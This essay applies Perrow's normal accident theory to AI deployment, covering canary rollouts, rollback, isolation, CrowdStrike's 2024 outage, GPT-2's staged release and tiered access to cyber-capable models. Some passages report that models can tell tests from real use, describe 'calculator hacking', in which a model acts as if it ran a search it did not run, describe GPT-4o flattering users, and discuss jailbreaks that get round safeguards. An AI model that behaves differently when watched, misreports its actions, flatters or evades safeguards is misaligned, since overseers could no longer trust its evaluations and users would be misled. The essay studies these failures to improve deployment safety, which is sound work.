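# Staged release, rollback and isolation in AI deployment as structural alternatives to safety culture

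## Why does normal accident theory prefer changing the design to improving the culture?

Normal accident theory is an account of why certain technologies fail badly even when competent and careful people run them. The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that adding warnings and safeguards, the usual engineering response to danger, fails in systems whose parts interact in unplanned ways and where failures spread too fast for anyone to stop them. He expected such systems to have a serious accident sooner or later. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, not because they happen often.

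Three measures in AI deployment change the design in roughly the way Perrow had in mind. Staged release makes a model available to a small share of traffic or to selected groups of users before releasing it more widely. Rollback returns a service to an earlier version of the model, the software around it, or the prompt (the standing instructions that steer the model). Isolation separates components, permissions or networks so that a fault in one cannot reach the others. The other approach is to improve safety culture, meaning an organisation's shared attitudes and habits towards risk, as distinct from its technical design and formal rules. Perrow thought this worthwhile but insufficient.

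### Complexity and coupling

The theory sorts systems along two dimensions. One is interactive complexity, the degree to which parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. Perrow (2001), in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory, lists its signs: parts are close together, several depend on one shared component, feedback loops run between them, and operators have to infer the state of the system from indirect information. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another links the two stages in this way. In an assembly line, by contrast, a breakdown in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with one near the end. Perrow calls such systems linear.

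Coupling is how directly and quickly a change in one part affects another. In a tightly coupled system, the process cannot be delayed, the steps must follow one order, and only one method achieves the goal. The system has little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. It may have buffers and substitutes, but only those its designers built in, whereas people in a loosely coupled system can often improvise them.

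A university is complex but loosely coupled. Its many parts affect each other in ways nobody planned, and Perrow remarks that universities value this. But a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher, students can take most courses in more than one order, and a dean can delay or retract a bad decision. A dam is tightly coupled but not complex. When part of it fails, everyone understands what has happened, but nothing stops the failure from spreading to the next part. Perrow is concerned with systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, and nuclear plants are his standard example.

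### Why trying harder does not remove the accident

Normal accident theory starts from the premise that nothing people build or run is perfect. Designs, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and surroundings all fail at times, so people add redundancy, buffers and alarms to guard against the failures they foresee. Occasionally, two or more small failures combine in a way that nobody anticipated in the design, procedures or training, and they get past the safeguards and confuse the operators. In a loosely coupled system, the operators have time to work out what is happening, but in a tightly coupled one the trouble spreads before they understand it.

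Four failures coincided at Three Mile Island. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. According to Perrow, the staff could easily have handled any one of the four alone. Together they produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators responded by cutting back the high-pressure injection, as they had been trained to do, which made matters worse. More than half of the core melted. Investigators blamed the operators, but the designers had never imagined that pockets of steam could mislead people reading the instruments.

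The main argument against relying on culture is that training and vigilance only work on hazards somebody has already imagined. A more conscientious crew at Three Mile Island might just have followed the wrong procedure more carefully. Perrow did not think the company had tried very hard to prevent accidents, but he was alarmed to think that one would eventually have happened even if the company had tried hard.

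Perrow's claim is limited to system accidents, which arise from unexpected interactions. He separates these from component failure accidents, which are far more common and which people could prevent. He puts the *Challenger* shuttle, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in the second class, because designers, managers and workers made large, avoidable mistakes in each. Even for these accidents, he looks beyond attitudes to production pressure, investigators who find it convenient to blame the operator, and firms that leave the public to bear the cost of accidents, none of which can be changed by urging people to be safer. He grants that "we can always try harder to be safe, of course, and should", but denies that trying harder can bring the risk of a system accident to zero.

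That denial is difficult to test. Perrow expects the accidents to be rare, so a complex, tightly coupled plant with a clean record does not refute it. It matters most where a single accident would be intolerable, because a low accident rate is not enough there.

### What advocates of safety culture mean by it

The standard definition of safety culture comes from the nuclear industry. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term in its 1986 report on Chernobyl. It defined the term in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the set of characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensures that safety issues have overriding priority and "receive the attention warranted by their significance".

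Half of the group's definition of safety culture concerns a framework that managers must build: clear lines of responsibility, enough staff to work without haste, an independent internal unit that oversees safety and reports to senior management, and a written policy that safety overrides production schedules when the two conflict. The other half concerns how individuals respond, especially by questioning what they see and resisting complacency. The group insists that good procedures are not enough if people carry them out mechanically. It also holds that the human mind is very good at spotting and removing potential problems. Three Mile Island offers some support for this, since by Perrow's own account the whole core might have melted but for the insight of someone who arrived fresh about two hours into the accident.

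Normal accident theory and the safety culture approach disagree about what causes accidents. The IAEA group traces almost every problem at a nuclear plant to human error of some kind, so it seeks the remedy in how people think and behave. In Perrow's pure case of a normal accident, nobody has done anything seriously wrong, so there is no error of attitude to correct.

Sociologists' second complaint is about how organisations use the idea. In *Taming Prometheus*, Silbey (2009) reviewed the literature on safety culture and found that researchers and managers often reduce it to the attitudes of individual workers, frequently those with the least authority. She also argues that talk of culture makes a hazardous system look manageable, so people stop considering whether to do without the system. The criticism about workers fits much of the later practice better than it fits the 1991 document,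 which especially addresses senior management.

### Who should decide, and what to do with the technology

Perrow also identified an organisational problem that goodwill cannot remove. Tightly coupled systems need centralised control, because events move fast and only the top of the organisation sees the state of the whole. Complex systems need decentralised control, because only the people close to the process can make sense of an odd interaction between small faults. A system with both properties needs both kinds of control at once, which he considered difficult and perhaps impossible. He found that risky systems usually erred towards centralisation, though he admitted that an immediate central response has advantages. Researchers who study "high-reliability organisations" believe that a strong culture can combine the two, but Perrow saw no clear solution except massive redesign, which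 would make the systems less efficient.

The dilemma also applies to AI. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every customer in one step, which is the most effective form of centralised control. But customers who have built the model into hospital records or bank payment systems will usually be the first to notice when it behaves strangely there.

If neither effort nor organisation is enough, the remaining choice is about the technology. Perrow's options are to abandon it, scale it back sharply, or redesign it so that its interactions become more linear and its coupling looser. The choice depends on how much harm one accident could do. Writing after the Fukushima disaster, Perrow (2011) held that some complex systems "are just too dangerous to exist". For others he proposed milder steps, such as making operators pay for the accidents they cause, running smaller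 plants, and moving them away from cities. He also saw no engineering reason to put storage pools for spent fuel on top of reactors, where a loss of power could set off the pools as well. Such changes cost money. He noted that Canada's reactors were reportedly more forgiving than the American design but far less efficient.

### The theory applied to AI

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, argued that AI systems might be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation. They are opaque, so nobody can formally prove how a neural network will behave, and after a failure it may be unclear whether the fault lay in a sensor, the training data or a hostile input. They are also fast, especially in financial trading, in cyberspace and on the battlefield, so a human supervisor may see an error too late to stop it. Learning from near misses is one of the main tools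 of a good safety culture, and opacity weakens it because with some AI applications nobody knows what a near miss would look like.

Maas allowed for exceptions, such as algorithms that advise on criminal sentencing. Courts and prisons still have to act on the advice, and their slowness leaves time to catch mistakes. Following the same logic, he proposed reducing coupling or opacity, limiting a system's speed or autonomy outside its intended setting, and encouraging variety among the AI systems in use so that they do not all fail together. He called these proposals largely speculative.

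Five years later, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) agreed with Maas in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* that AI was complex. For example, older translation software worked in separate steps with a check at each, whereas a single neural network now does the whole job without those checks. But they judged that AI models were not yet tightly coupled, because few systems connected one model to another, and they expected this to change. They differed from Maas largely because he counted the market or weapon to which an algorithm is attached as part of the system, while they looked mainly at the links between models.

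Bianchi and colleagues add two properties of AI, easy availability and incompleteness, to Perrow's two dimensions. Few organisations can build a reactor, but anyone with modest hardware can run many AI models, so the possible points of failure are spread across the world. AI systems are also incomplete, in that they work only up to a certain level of accuracy, and Bianchi and colleagues ask whether anyone would accept a nuclear plant that worked correctly 80 per cent of the time. Accuracy is often lower still in a setting unlike the one that produced the training data.

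Adding AI's wide availability and frequent small failures to Perrow's theory strengthens the case against relying on culture alone. No one can instil the same habits in an unlimited number of operators, and an AI model routinely produces the kind of small failures that combine to cause Perrow's accidents. But wide availability also limits redesign, because a design change reaches only the copies of a model that somebody still controls. Of Perrow's options, Bianchi and colleagues rule out abandonment, on the ground that hopes for a better future usually involve better AI. That is more an assertion about what people want than an argument about risk, but it leaves only restriction and redesign.

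The gap noted in 2023 has since narrowed. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) lists "strong coupling" among the dangers of systems in which many AI agents (programs that pursue tasks with some independence) work together. Agents that accept each other's output without checking it can pass an error along faster than agents that check. This does not mean that every AI product is prone to accidents like Three Mile Island. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that anyone who applies Perrow's theory to a particular deployment should explain which interactions matter in it. A chatbot that only drafts text for a person to read is loosely coupled to the world, even if its workings are opaque.

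### What the three measures change

Staged release mainly reduces the number of people exposed to an accident. Perrow observed that an accident becomes a catastrophe only when there are people nearby who have no warning. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 chemical releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential, but the other conditions for a disaster were absent each time. Offering a new model to one per cent of users limits the damage in a similar way, but it does not change the links between the system's parts. The pause before the next step does loosen coupling, since the possibility of delay is the first item on Perrow's list of the features of loose coupling. But the pause only delays a change from reaching most users. It does not slow the running service, where an agent with access to a bank account can still move money in seconds.

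Rollback comes closer to what Perrow meant, because an earlier version is a substitute, and being able to retract a decision is a mark of a loosely coupled system. However, his list also treats substitutes that exist only because designers prepared them as typical of tight coupling, and a stored earlier version is one of these. It helps with the failures for which someone planned a way to revert. Rollback also happens after the fault has appeared, so it shortens the harm but does not undo what the model has already done, such as sending an email or making a payment. Withdrawal, which ends all access to a model, does not loosen the coupling unless users have a fallback, such as another supplier or a manual procedure. Without a fallback, stopping the original harm may cause a different one.

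Of the three measures, only isolation directly reduces both complexity and coupling. Components with few connections have fewer ways to interact unexpectedly, and a failure in one is less likely to spread to the next. Air traffic control is a good example. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) otherwise find Perrow too pessimistic, but in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* they describe how its designers divided the sky into sectors, restricted handovers between them, and kept planes far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes in time. Perrow recommended the same approach more generally. In *Normal Accidents*, a Montreal Review essay on his work, he praises modular designs, which allow for some parts failing and keep the failure inside one module. In *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity* (1999), he proposed splitting risky systems into units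 joined by monitored links.

Bianchi and colleagues give a small example of such a link. In a car that takes spoken orders through a language model, the driver confirms an order on a screen before the car acts. The screen slows the car's response and adds a part that can fail. Perrow accepted that decoupling reduces efficiency. The loss may be large for AI agents, because much of their usefulness comes from the connections that isolation would cut.

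## How does a gradual rollout limit harm, and which failures does it miss?

A gradual rollout is a staged release that starts with a small share of traffic, called the canary, and raises the share if no fault appears. Web companies have good reason to work this way. At Google, for example, most incidents begin when a new program or configuration goes live, according to *Canarying Releases*, a chapter from the company's guidance on running reliable services.

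A canary limits how far a fault spreads but does not make faults less likely. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, explains in *Software Deployment, Speed, and Safety* why limiting the spread matters. A machine that is down for one month a year is available about 92 per cent of the time. Two such machines, either of which can carry the load, provide service 99.3 per cent of the time if they fail independently, but only 92 per cent if they always fail together. A faulty update sent everywhere at once makes them fail together. In Perrow's terms, it couples machines that the designers meant to keep separate.

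### From offline tests to full traffic

Engineers first test a new version offline, which removes the obvious faults, but a test environment never quite matches the live service. Language models can also often tell a test from real use, and may behave differently when they do. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9 per cent of transcripts from standard evaluations as tests, compared with about 5 per cent of those from real users.

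Testing the new version on a copy of live traffic comes closer to real conditions. The old version answers users while the new version receives the same requests, and engineers study the new version's answers before discarding them. Google warns that the two versions can still affect each other, for instance through a shared cache that makes the new one look faster than it is.

OpenAI does something similar with recorded conversations. Williams and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model rewrite a reply in each, and counted how often it misbehaved in any of 20 ways. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For types of forbidden content whose rate later rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, this replay predicted the direction of the change 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

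The predicted rates were less dependable. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, but GPT-5.4 engaged in "calculator hacking" 21 times as often as predicted. In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Across all 20 categories, the method did no better than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one.

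Replay is harder still for agents, because an unreleased model with access to live tools could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second model to simulate the tools' responses. When they gave that model enough context, such as the original conversation and the code as it stood at the time, a third model could not distinguish the simulated sessions from real ones.

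The canary stage then exposes a small share of real users to the new version. In Google's example, a new version fails on 20 per cent of requests but receives only 5 per cent of the traffic, so the error rate of the whole service is 1 per cent. The small share limits the damage but also makes the fault easy to overlook on a chart of the whole service. Engineers therefore compare the canary with a control group that uses the old version at the same time. Comparing the service before and after the release is much weaker, because people use it differently on different days, such as a Sunday and a Monday. In *Safe Velocity*, a study of Microsoft's practice, Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2019) estimated that before-and-after comparisons reliably detect only changes of about 10 per cent or more. With a randomly chosen control group, engineers can often detect changes of less than 1 per cent.

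Microsoft's Office group repeats this comparison in increasingly large groups, called rings. The first ring has at most a few hundred people, mainly developers and staff volunteers, and runs for up to a week. At that size, engineers look only for serious faults that worsen a basic measure, such as the crash rate, by about 10 per cent. Later rings take in thousands of employees, then outside volunteers, and finally the public. Public trials last two to four weeks or longer and can detect changes of about 0.5 per cent.

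Xia and colleagues examined hundreds of these rollouts. In the early rings, 35 per cent produced a significant change in at least one basic measure, and 79 per cent of those did so within three days. Releasing to small groups first can therefore reveal many changes quickly, but these figures do not measure how many accidents the method prevented, since some of the changes may have been harmless or due to chance. Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that the navigation company Waze estimates canaries can prevent a quarter of its incidents.

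How long to wait before expanding is partly a matter of judgement. Brooker notes that engineers learn nothing from waiting a set number of hours if nobody uses the new version, and that counting requests ignores how the kinds of requests people make vary over time. Microsoft counts busy periods, such as working days. If the canary does clearly worse than the control group, engineers or an automatic rule stop the rollout and restore the old version. Otherwise, they increase the new version's share and repeat the comparison.

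### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

The security company CrowdStrike makes the Falcon sensor, a program that watches Windows computers for signs of attack. The company updates the sensor with new versions of the program and with small files of detection rules, which let it respond quickly to new threats. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty rules file without releasing it in stages, and computers around the world crashed. The Hacker News (2024) put the number in the millions, and VWO's *A Product Team Guide to Safe Feature Releases Using Progressive Rollouts*, a marketing text, gives 8.5 million.

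CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between one type of rule, which was defined to use 21 inputs, and the sensor, which supplied only 20. Nobody noticed for months because every test and every earlier rule of this type accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor never tried to read it. When one of the new rules required a particular value, the sensor tried to read a 21st input that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

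Several safeguards failed together, much as in Perrow's account of Three Mile Island. The program that checked new rules also assumed 21 items, and the sensor didn't check whether it was reading past the end of the list. CrowdStrike had released four rules of this type since March without trouble, and it relied partly on that record when it sent out the next two.

A canary would almost certainly have caught this fault, because an affected machine crashed as soon as the sensor applied the new rule. But a canary of 1 per cent of 8.5 million machines would have crashed 85,000 of them, which is a good reason to start with a few hundred of CrowdStrike's own. Stopping the rollout would not have repaired the crashed machines. Recovery took days. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) recorded more than 97 per cent of Windows sensors back online on 24 July and about 99 per cent, close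 to the normal level, on 29 July.

CrowdStrike then corrected the count, added the missing check and wrote tests that put a specific value in every position. New rules now go to a canary and then through successive rings, with a waiting period after each, and customers can choose when and where to accept them. The company also hired two outside firms to review its code.

The rules file was configuration rather than program code, and CrowdStrike distinguishes it from the AI models in the same product. AI services also have configuration, such as system prompts and filters, that a company can change without changing the model. A gradual rollout does not protect against changes that bypass it, and companies are most tempted to exempt urgent changes. Brooker notes that attackers may learn of a security flaw as soon as its owner does, so releasing the fix slowly is also risky.

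### What a clean canary proves

CrowdStrike's fault would have shown up on almost any machine that received the file. Many language model failures are much rarer, and whether a canary reveals them depends on how many interactions it includes. If each interaction fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n interactions is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose a service handles 100 million interactions a day and sends 1 per cent of them, or one million, to a new version for one day. If the new version fails once in 100,000 interactions, this canary release produces about 10 failures. Releasing it to everyone and taking three days to notice and reverse the change would produce about 3,000. Most of the reduction comes from the smaller share of traffic. The rest depends on the team acting after one day instead of three, which is not certain, because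 a full release produces evidence a hundred times faster.

If a failure occurs once in a million interactions, there is about a 63 per cent chance that it will appear at least once in the canary. In more than a third of such rollouts, the team sees no case and goes ahead, and the service then produces about 100 of these failures a day.

A canary with no failures only sets an upper limit on the failure rate. At 95 per cent confidence, the limit is the failure rate p at which the probability of seeing no failures in n interactions, (1 − p)^n, equals 0.05. For large n, this is about 3/n. A million clean interactions are thus compatible with a rate of up to three in a million, or about 300 failures a day in a full deployment handling 100 million interactions a day. That may be acceptable for garbled answers but not for working instructions for a chemical weapon. Lowering the limit to one failure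 a day would take 300 million clean interactions, which a 1 per cent canary would need 300 days to collect.

These figures assume that the old version never fails in the same way. It usually does, so the team has to decide whether the new version fails more often. Suppose the old rate is 5 in a million and the new version doubles it. A team that stops the rollout when it sees ten or more cases will miss the doubling 46 per cent of the time, and will also stop about 3 per cent of harmless releases.

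Xia and colleagues' rule of thumb is that detecting a relative change Δ in a measure with mean μ and standard deviation σ takes about 16σ²/(Δμ)² users in each group. For a rare yes-or-no failure with rate p, this is roughly 16/(pΔ²). If the sample is counted in interactions instead of users, detecting a 10 per cent rise in a failure that occurs once in 100 interactions takes about 160,000 interactions in each group. For a failure that occurs once in 100,000, it takes 160 million, more than the whole service handles in a day.

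The calculations also hold only if the team recognises every failure. If its checks miss half of them, the upper limit in the example doubles to 600 a day. The interactions must be independent too, because a million messages from a few thousand heavy users contain much less information than a million from different people. Finally, canary users must resemble everyone else. Those in Microsoft's early rings do not, since employees of one company tend to use the software for similar work.

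### Failures that escape

Some harms take longer to appear than any team is willing to wait. A programming assistant may introduce a security hole that nobody finds for months, and a user may gradually come to depend on a chatbot. A larger canary does not help with either. Google advises running a canary for at least as long as one complete unit of work takes, so if an agent's task takes a week, a one-day canary will end before any task is finished.

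The failure rate among ordinary users during a canary is a poor guide to how often a model will fail under attack, because attackers look for the requests that make it fail. They may not be in the canary, or they may wait for the full release. Once one of them publishes a working method, a failure that almost never occurred can become common within hours, even though the model has not changed.

A gradual rollout also misses harms that nobody measures. A web server that fails usually returns an error code, but when a language model fluently recommends the wrong dose of a drug, the server records a success. Google recommends using no more than about a dozen measures, since too many produce false alarms. Its calculation of what a canary puts at risk covers only availability, not incidents such as data leaks. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o passed a comparison with a control group, but the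 company later withdrew it because it flattered users.

Asking users for feedback does not catch every failure. In 2017, Microsoft tried a new default view in the Android version of Word, and most of the volunteers who commented liked it. Usage data showed that engagement rose only among people who edited documents, about 30 per cent of users. Engagement fell among those who only read them, and Microsoft redesigned the feature.

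### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

A small test can help estimate the risk of failures that did not appear in it. A language model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a request it refuses today may succeed on the thousandth try. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) bases its estimates on this variation. It defines a request's elicitation probability as the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If n requests have probabilities p₁ to pₙ and each receives one answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). This is the canary formula without the assumption that all requests are equally risky.

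Much of the danger often comes from the few requests most likely to produce a harmful response, so Jones and colleagues tried to predict how high that probability would go. They measured the probability p for each of up to 1,000 requests, converted it into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and kept the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods, suggests that for the top scores, log S(ψ) is approximately a straight line, aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the fraction of requests that score above ψ. They fitted the line to the ten scores and extended it to estimate the highest probability in a much larger set of requests.

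They tested this on several Claude models, using machine-written requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent when they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000. It was too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

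These forecasts are useful for a release decision, but rough. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. Most of the tests also measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute, although a model can give the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller test that accepted any answer containing a telltale keyword, the method was right 75 per cent of the time in predicting when the worst request would succeed more often than not. Jones and colleagues also forecast power-seeking choices with some success, but only in multiple-choice questions.

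The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale. In the worked example, a year of full traffic is 36,500 times as large as the one-day canary. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend that far, but they have not tested it. They also did not study attackers who adapt to the model or users who find new uses for it.

Several later papers reduce the computation needed for this measurement. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses signals inside the model to concentrate sampling on half-finished answers that seem likely to turn out badly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a better way to score estimates of probabilities as low as one in a billion. These methods help estimate how often a model fails on a known kind of request, but they cannot show which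 requests users will send next year.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) forecasts the risk from unseen requests. It used 30 per cent of a set of 7,725 harmful requests to predict the worst risks in the remaining 70 per cent, and the forecasts were reliable. This was a much easier test than the one Jones and colleagues set, because the second group was little more than twice the size of the first and all the requests were paraphrases of the same 309 originals.

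Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to forecast after release. A team could take requests from the canary, run each many times, and watch whether the highest elicitation probability was rising, without waiting for a real failure. The team would still have to know which behaviour to look for. Williams and colleagues tried to relax that requirement by having an automated system search replayed conversations for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. In a retrospective test, the system found calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. This is its only known success, and the behaviour was fairly common. OpenAI does not expect the replay to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A service handling 100 million messages a day could have up to 500 such cases daily.

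## What is gained by giving a new model to selected groups first?

Developers use a canary to find faults, so its users should be as typical as possible. With staged access, the developer controls who holds a capability and chooses the first users because they differ from the general public. It may trust them more, or they may have something to repair before everyone else gets the model. A stage of access can last for months, while a gradual rollout usually ends within days or weeks, once the measurements look acceptable. The right time to end a stage depends partly on events outside the company, such as how quickly software makers fix the flaws that the model can find.

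Staged access also keeps the model from attackers for a while, who can wait for a canary release to end. In Perrow's terms, staged access adds slack between a capability's arrival and its general use, but the slack helps only if people use it to prepare.

### GPT-2 and the ideas that followed

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019, was an early and much-debated case of staged release. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or fill social media with abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company released four versions, from smallest to largest. The version with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) came out in February, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion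 in November.

In those nine months, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It found people discussing misuse, but they showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. It found no direct misuse in public forums, though it acknowledged that governments and skilled criminals would be much harder to observe.

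Four outside institutions partnered with OpenAI to study the model. Researchers at Cornell University showed people fake news stories chosen from the best of the model's output. Readers found stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66 per cent of the time. The two larger versions each scored about 75 per cent, close to the score for real *New York Times* articles, so the largest version was little more convincing than the second largest. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the largest version's text with about 95 per cent accuracy. OpenAI judged the risk acceptable and released the full model.

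This doesn't show whether the delay prevented any harm. Perhaps the forums stayed quiet because GPT-2 was too weak to be worth misusing. OpenAI also only partly controlled the delay, since two sets of students reproduced the model independently. One student decided not to publish his version, but the other group published a similar model, partly to show that it was feasible. By November, Solaiman and colleagues accepted that secrecy was no longer a workable strategy.

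Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argued that OpenAI had relied on the wrong kind of control when it released GPT-2, withholding information and then giving it out in portions. A smaller model is worse at harmless tasks as well as harmful ones. Anyone who downloads it can alter it or pass it on, and the developer cannot take it back. Shevlane saw no point at which users know enough to use a technology well but too little to misuse it. He cited DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users either could not run it or found substitute code and gained full use of it.

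His alternative, structured access, keeps the model on the developer's servers and lets people use it remotely. The developer limits what each user may do, through the software or by vetting the user, and prevents anyone from modifying or copying the model to escape those limits. OpenAI did this with GPT-3, permitting some uses, such as picking out keywords, banning others, such as spam, and judging the rest case by case. It could also monitor customers and cut off those who broke the rules. A developer can therefore reverse a stage of access, which OpenAI could not do with any of GPT-2's stages.

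Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted release options into six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through a programming interface, downloadable and fully open. More open release makes outside research easier but the model harder to control. Staged release is an awkward fit because it means moving between levels over time, and the plan can fail partway. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. Solaiman noted that serious research into a model's social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years.

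### Use inside the company

A new model's first users are its developer's own staff. At this stage the fewest people have access to the model, and they can start fixing the weaknesses it could be used to exploit. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent several weeks using Claude Mythos Preview to search for security flaws before it announced the model on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to that machine.

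OpenAI did something similar in October with an unreleased model specialised in security. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the model produced 948 working ways to turn limited access to a standard Linux desktop into full control of the machine, at a cost of about $1.2 million. OpenAI says it is reporting the flaws and submitting fixes, starting with the most serious. During the ten-day search, other contributors fixed more than 100 further flaws of the same type, so the company was not far ahead of everyone else.

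Internal use is also the stage outsiders can check least. As Solaiman points out, only the developer can study a fully closed system, and the public may not know it exists. A model kept inside the company can still do harm, because staff may connect it to the company's code and networks.

### From a closed list to tiers of access

Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software. They used it to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, partly to bring in industries such as power, water and healthcare that were scarce in the first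 group (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

On 9 June, Anthropic released its next model in two versions with different safeguards, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of Glasswing partners. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check requests to Fable 5, and when they detect a risky one about cybersecurity, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, to make it less likely that a harmful one would get through.

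To reach Mythos Preview, an outsider had to get past Anthropic's control of its accounts and servers. Fable 5 gives the whole public access to the model that has the restricted capability, so its safeguards have to block that capability. A jailbreak is a prompt that tricks the safeguards. Most jailbreaks unlock one narrow behaviour, but a universal one would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour and largely erase the difference between the two products. At the end of June, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak of Fable 5, but thought it was probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

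In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with a second scheme, which had given vetted security teams looser safeguards on its other models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers above general access. Anthropic tested them by having Claude Opus 5.5, a generally available model, attempt ten simulated cyber operations five times each under each level's safeguards. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) report the results.

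| Access | Who can get it | Main security work allowed | Results of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Anyone | Reviewing code, finding flaws in one's own code, fixing known flaws | Safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt |
| Defense | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Safeguards intervened in 46 attempts; the other 4 succeeded |
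| Red Team | Organisations only | Simulated attacks on systems they have permission to test | No intervention; 34 of 50 succeeded |
| Specialized | A few organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Tests of high-risk systems such as power grids and flight systems | 67.6 per cent success with no safeguards |

In this test, a user with Red Team Access got as much help from the model as a user facing no safeguards. Real-time blocks still apply to certain acts, such as deploying ransomware, but otherwise this tier depends on choosing trustworthy users and monitoring what they do. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that the tier also requires controlled credentials and phishing-resistant logins. The test consisted of attacks, so it shows little about how often Defense Access interferes with legitimate work.

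By late November, Anthropic had repeated the split with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. By default, Mythos users must let the company keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring.

OpenAI has a comparable system. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave security researchers and organisations it had vetted a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails. OpenAI seems to have kept separate versions in its next generation of models, since Anthropic compares its own models with GPT-6 Astra on most tasks but with "GPT-6 Cyber" on one of the security tests.

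### Did the first recipients use the time?

The first recipients found flaws much faster than anyone could fix them. A head start protects people only if someone confirms a flaw, reports it and writes a fix, and users install the fix, before attackers have a comparable model. An AI model greatly speeds up finding flaws, but people still do much of the rest.

Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks, according to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Organisations that controlled their own code could act quickly. Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

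Open-source software fared worse, because volunteers maintain much of it. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. It was still early in the 90 days the industry usually allows before a flaw becomes public. But serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its reports.

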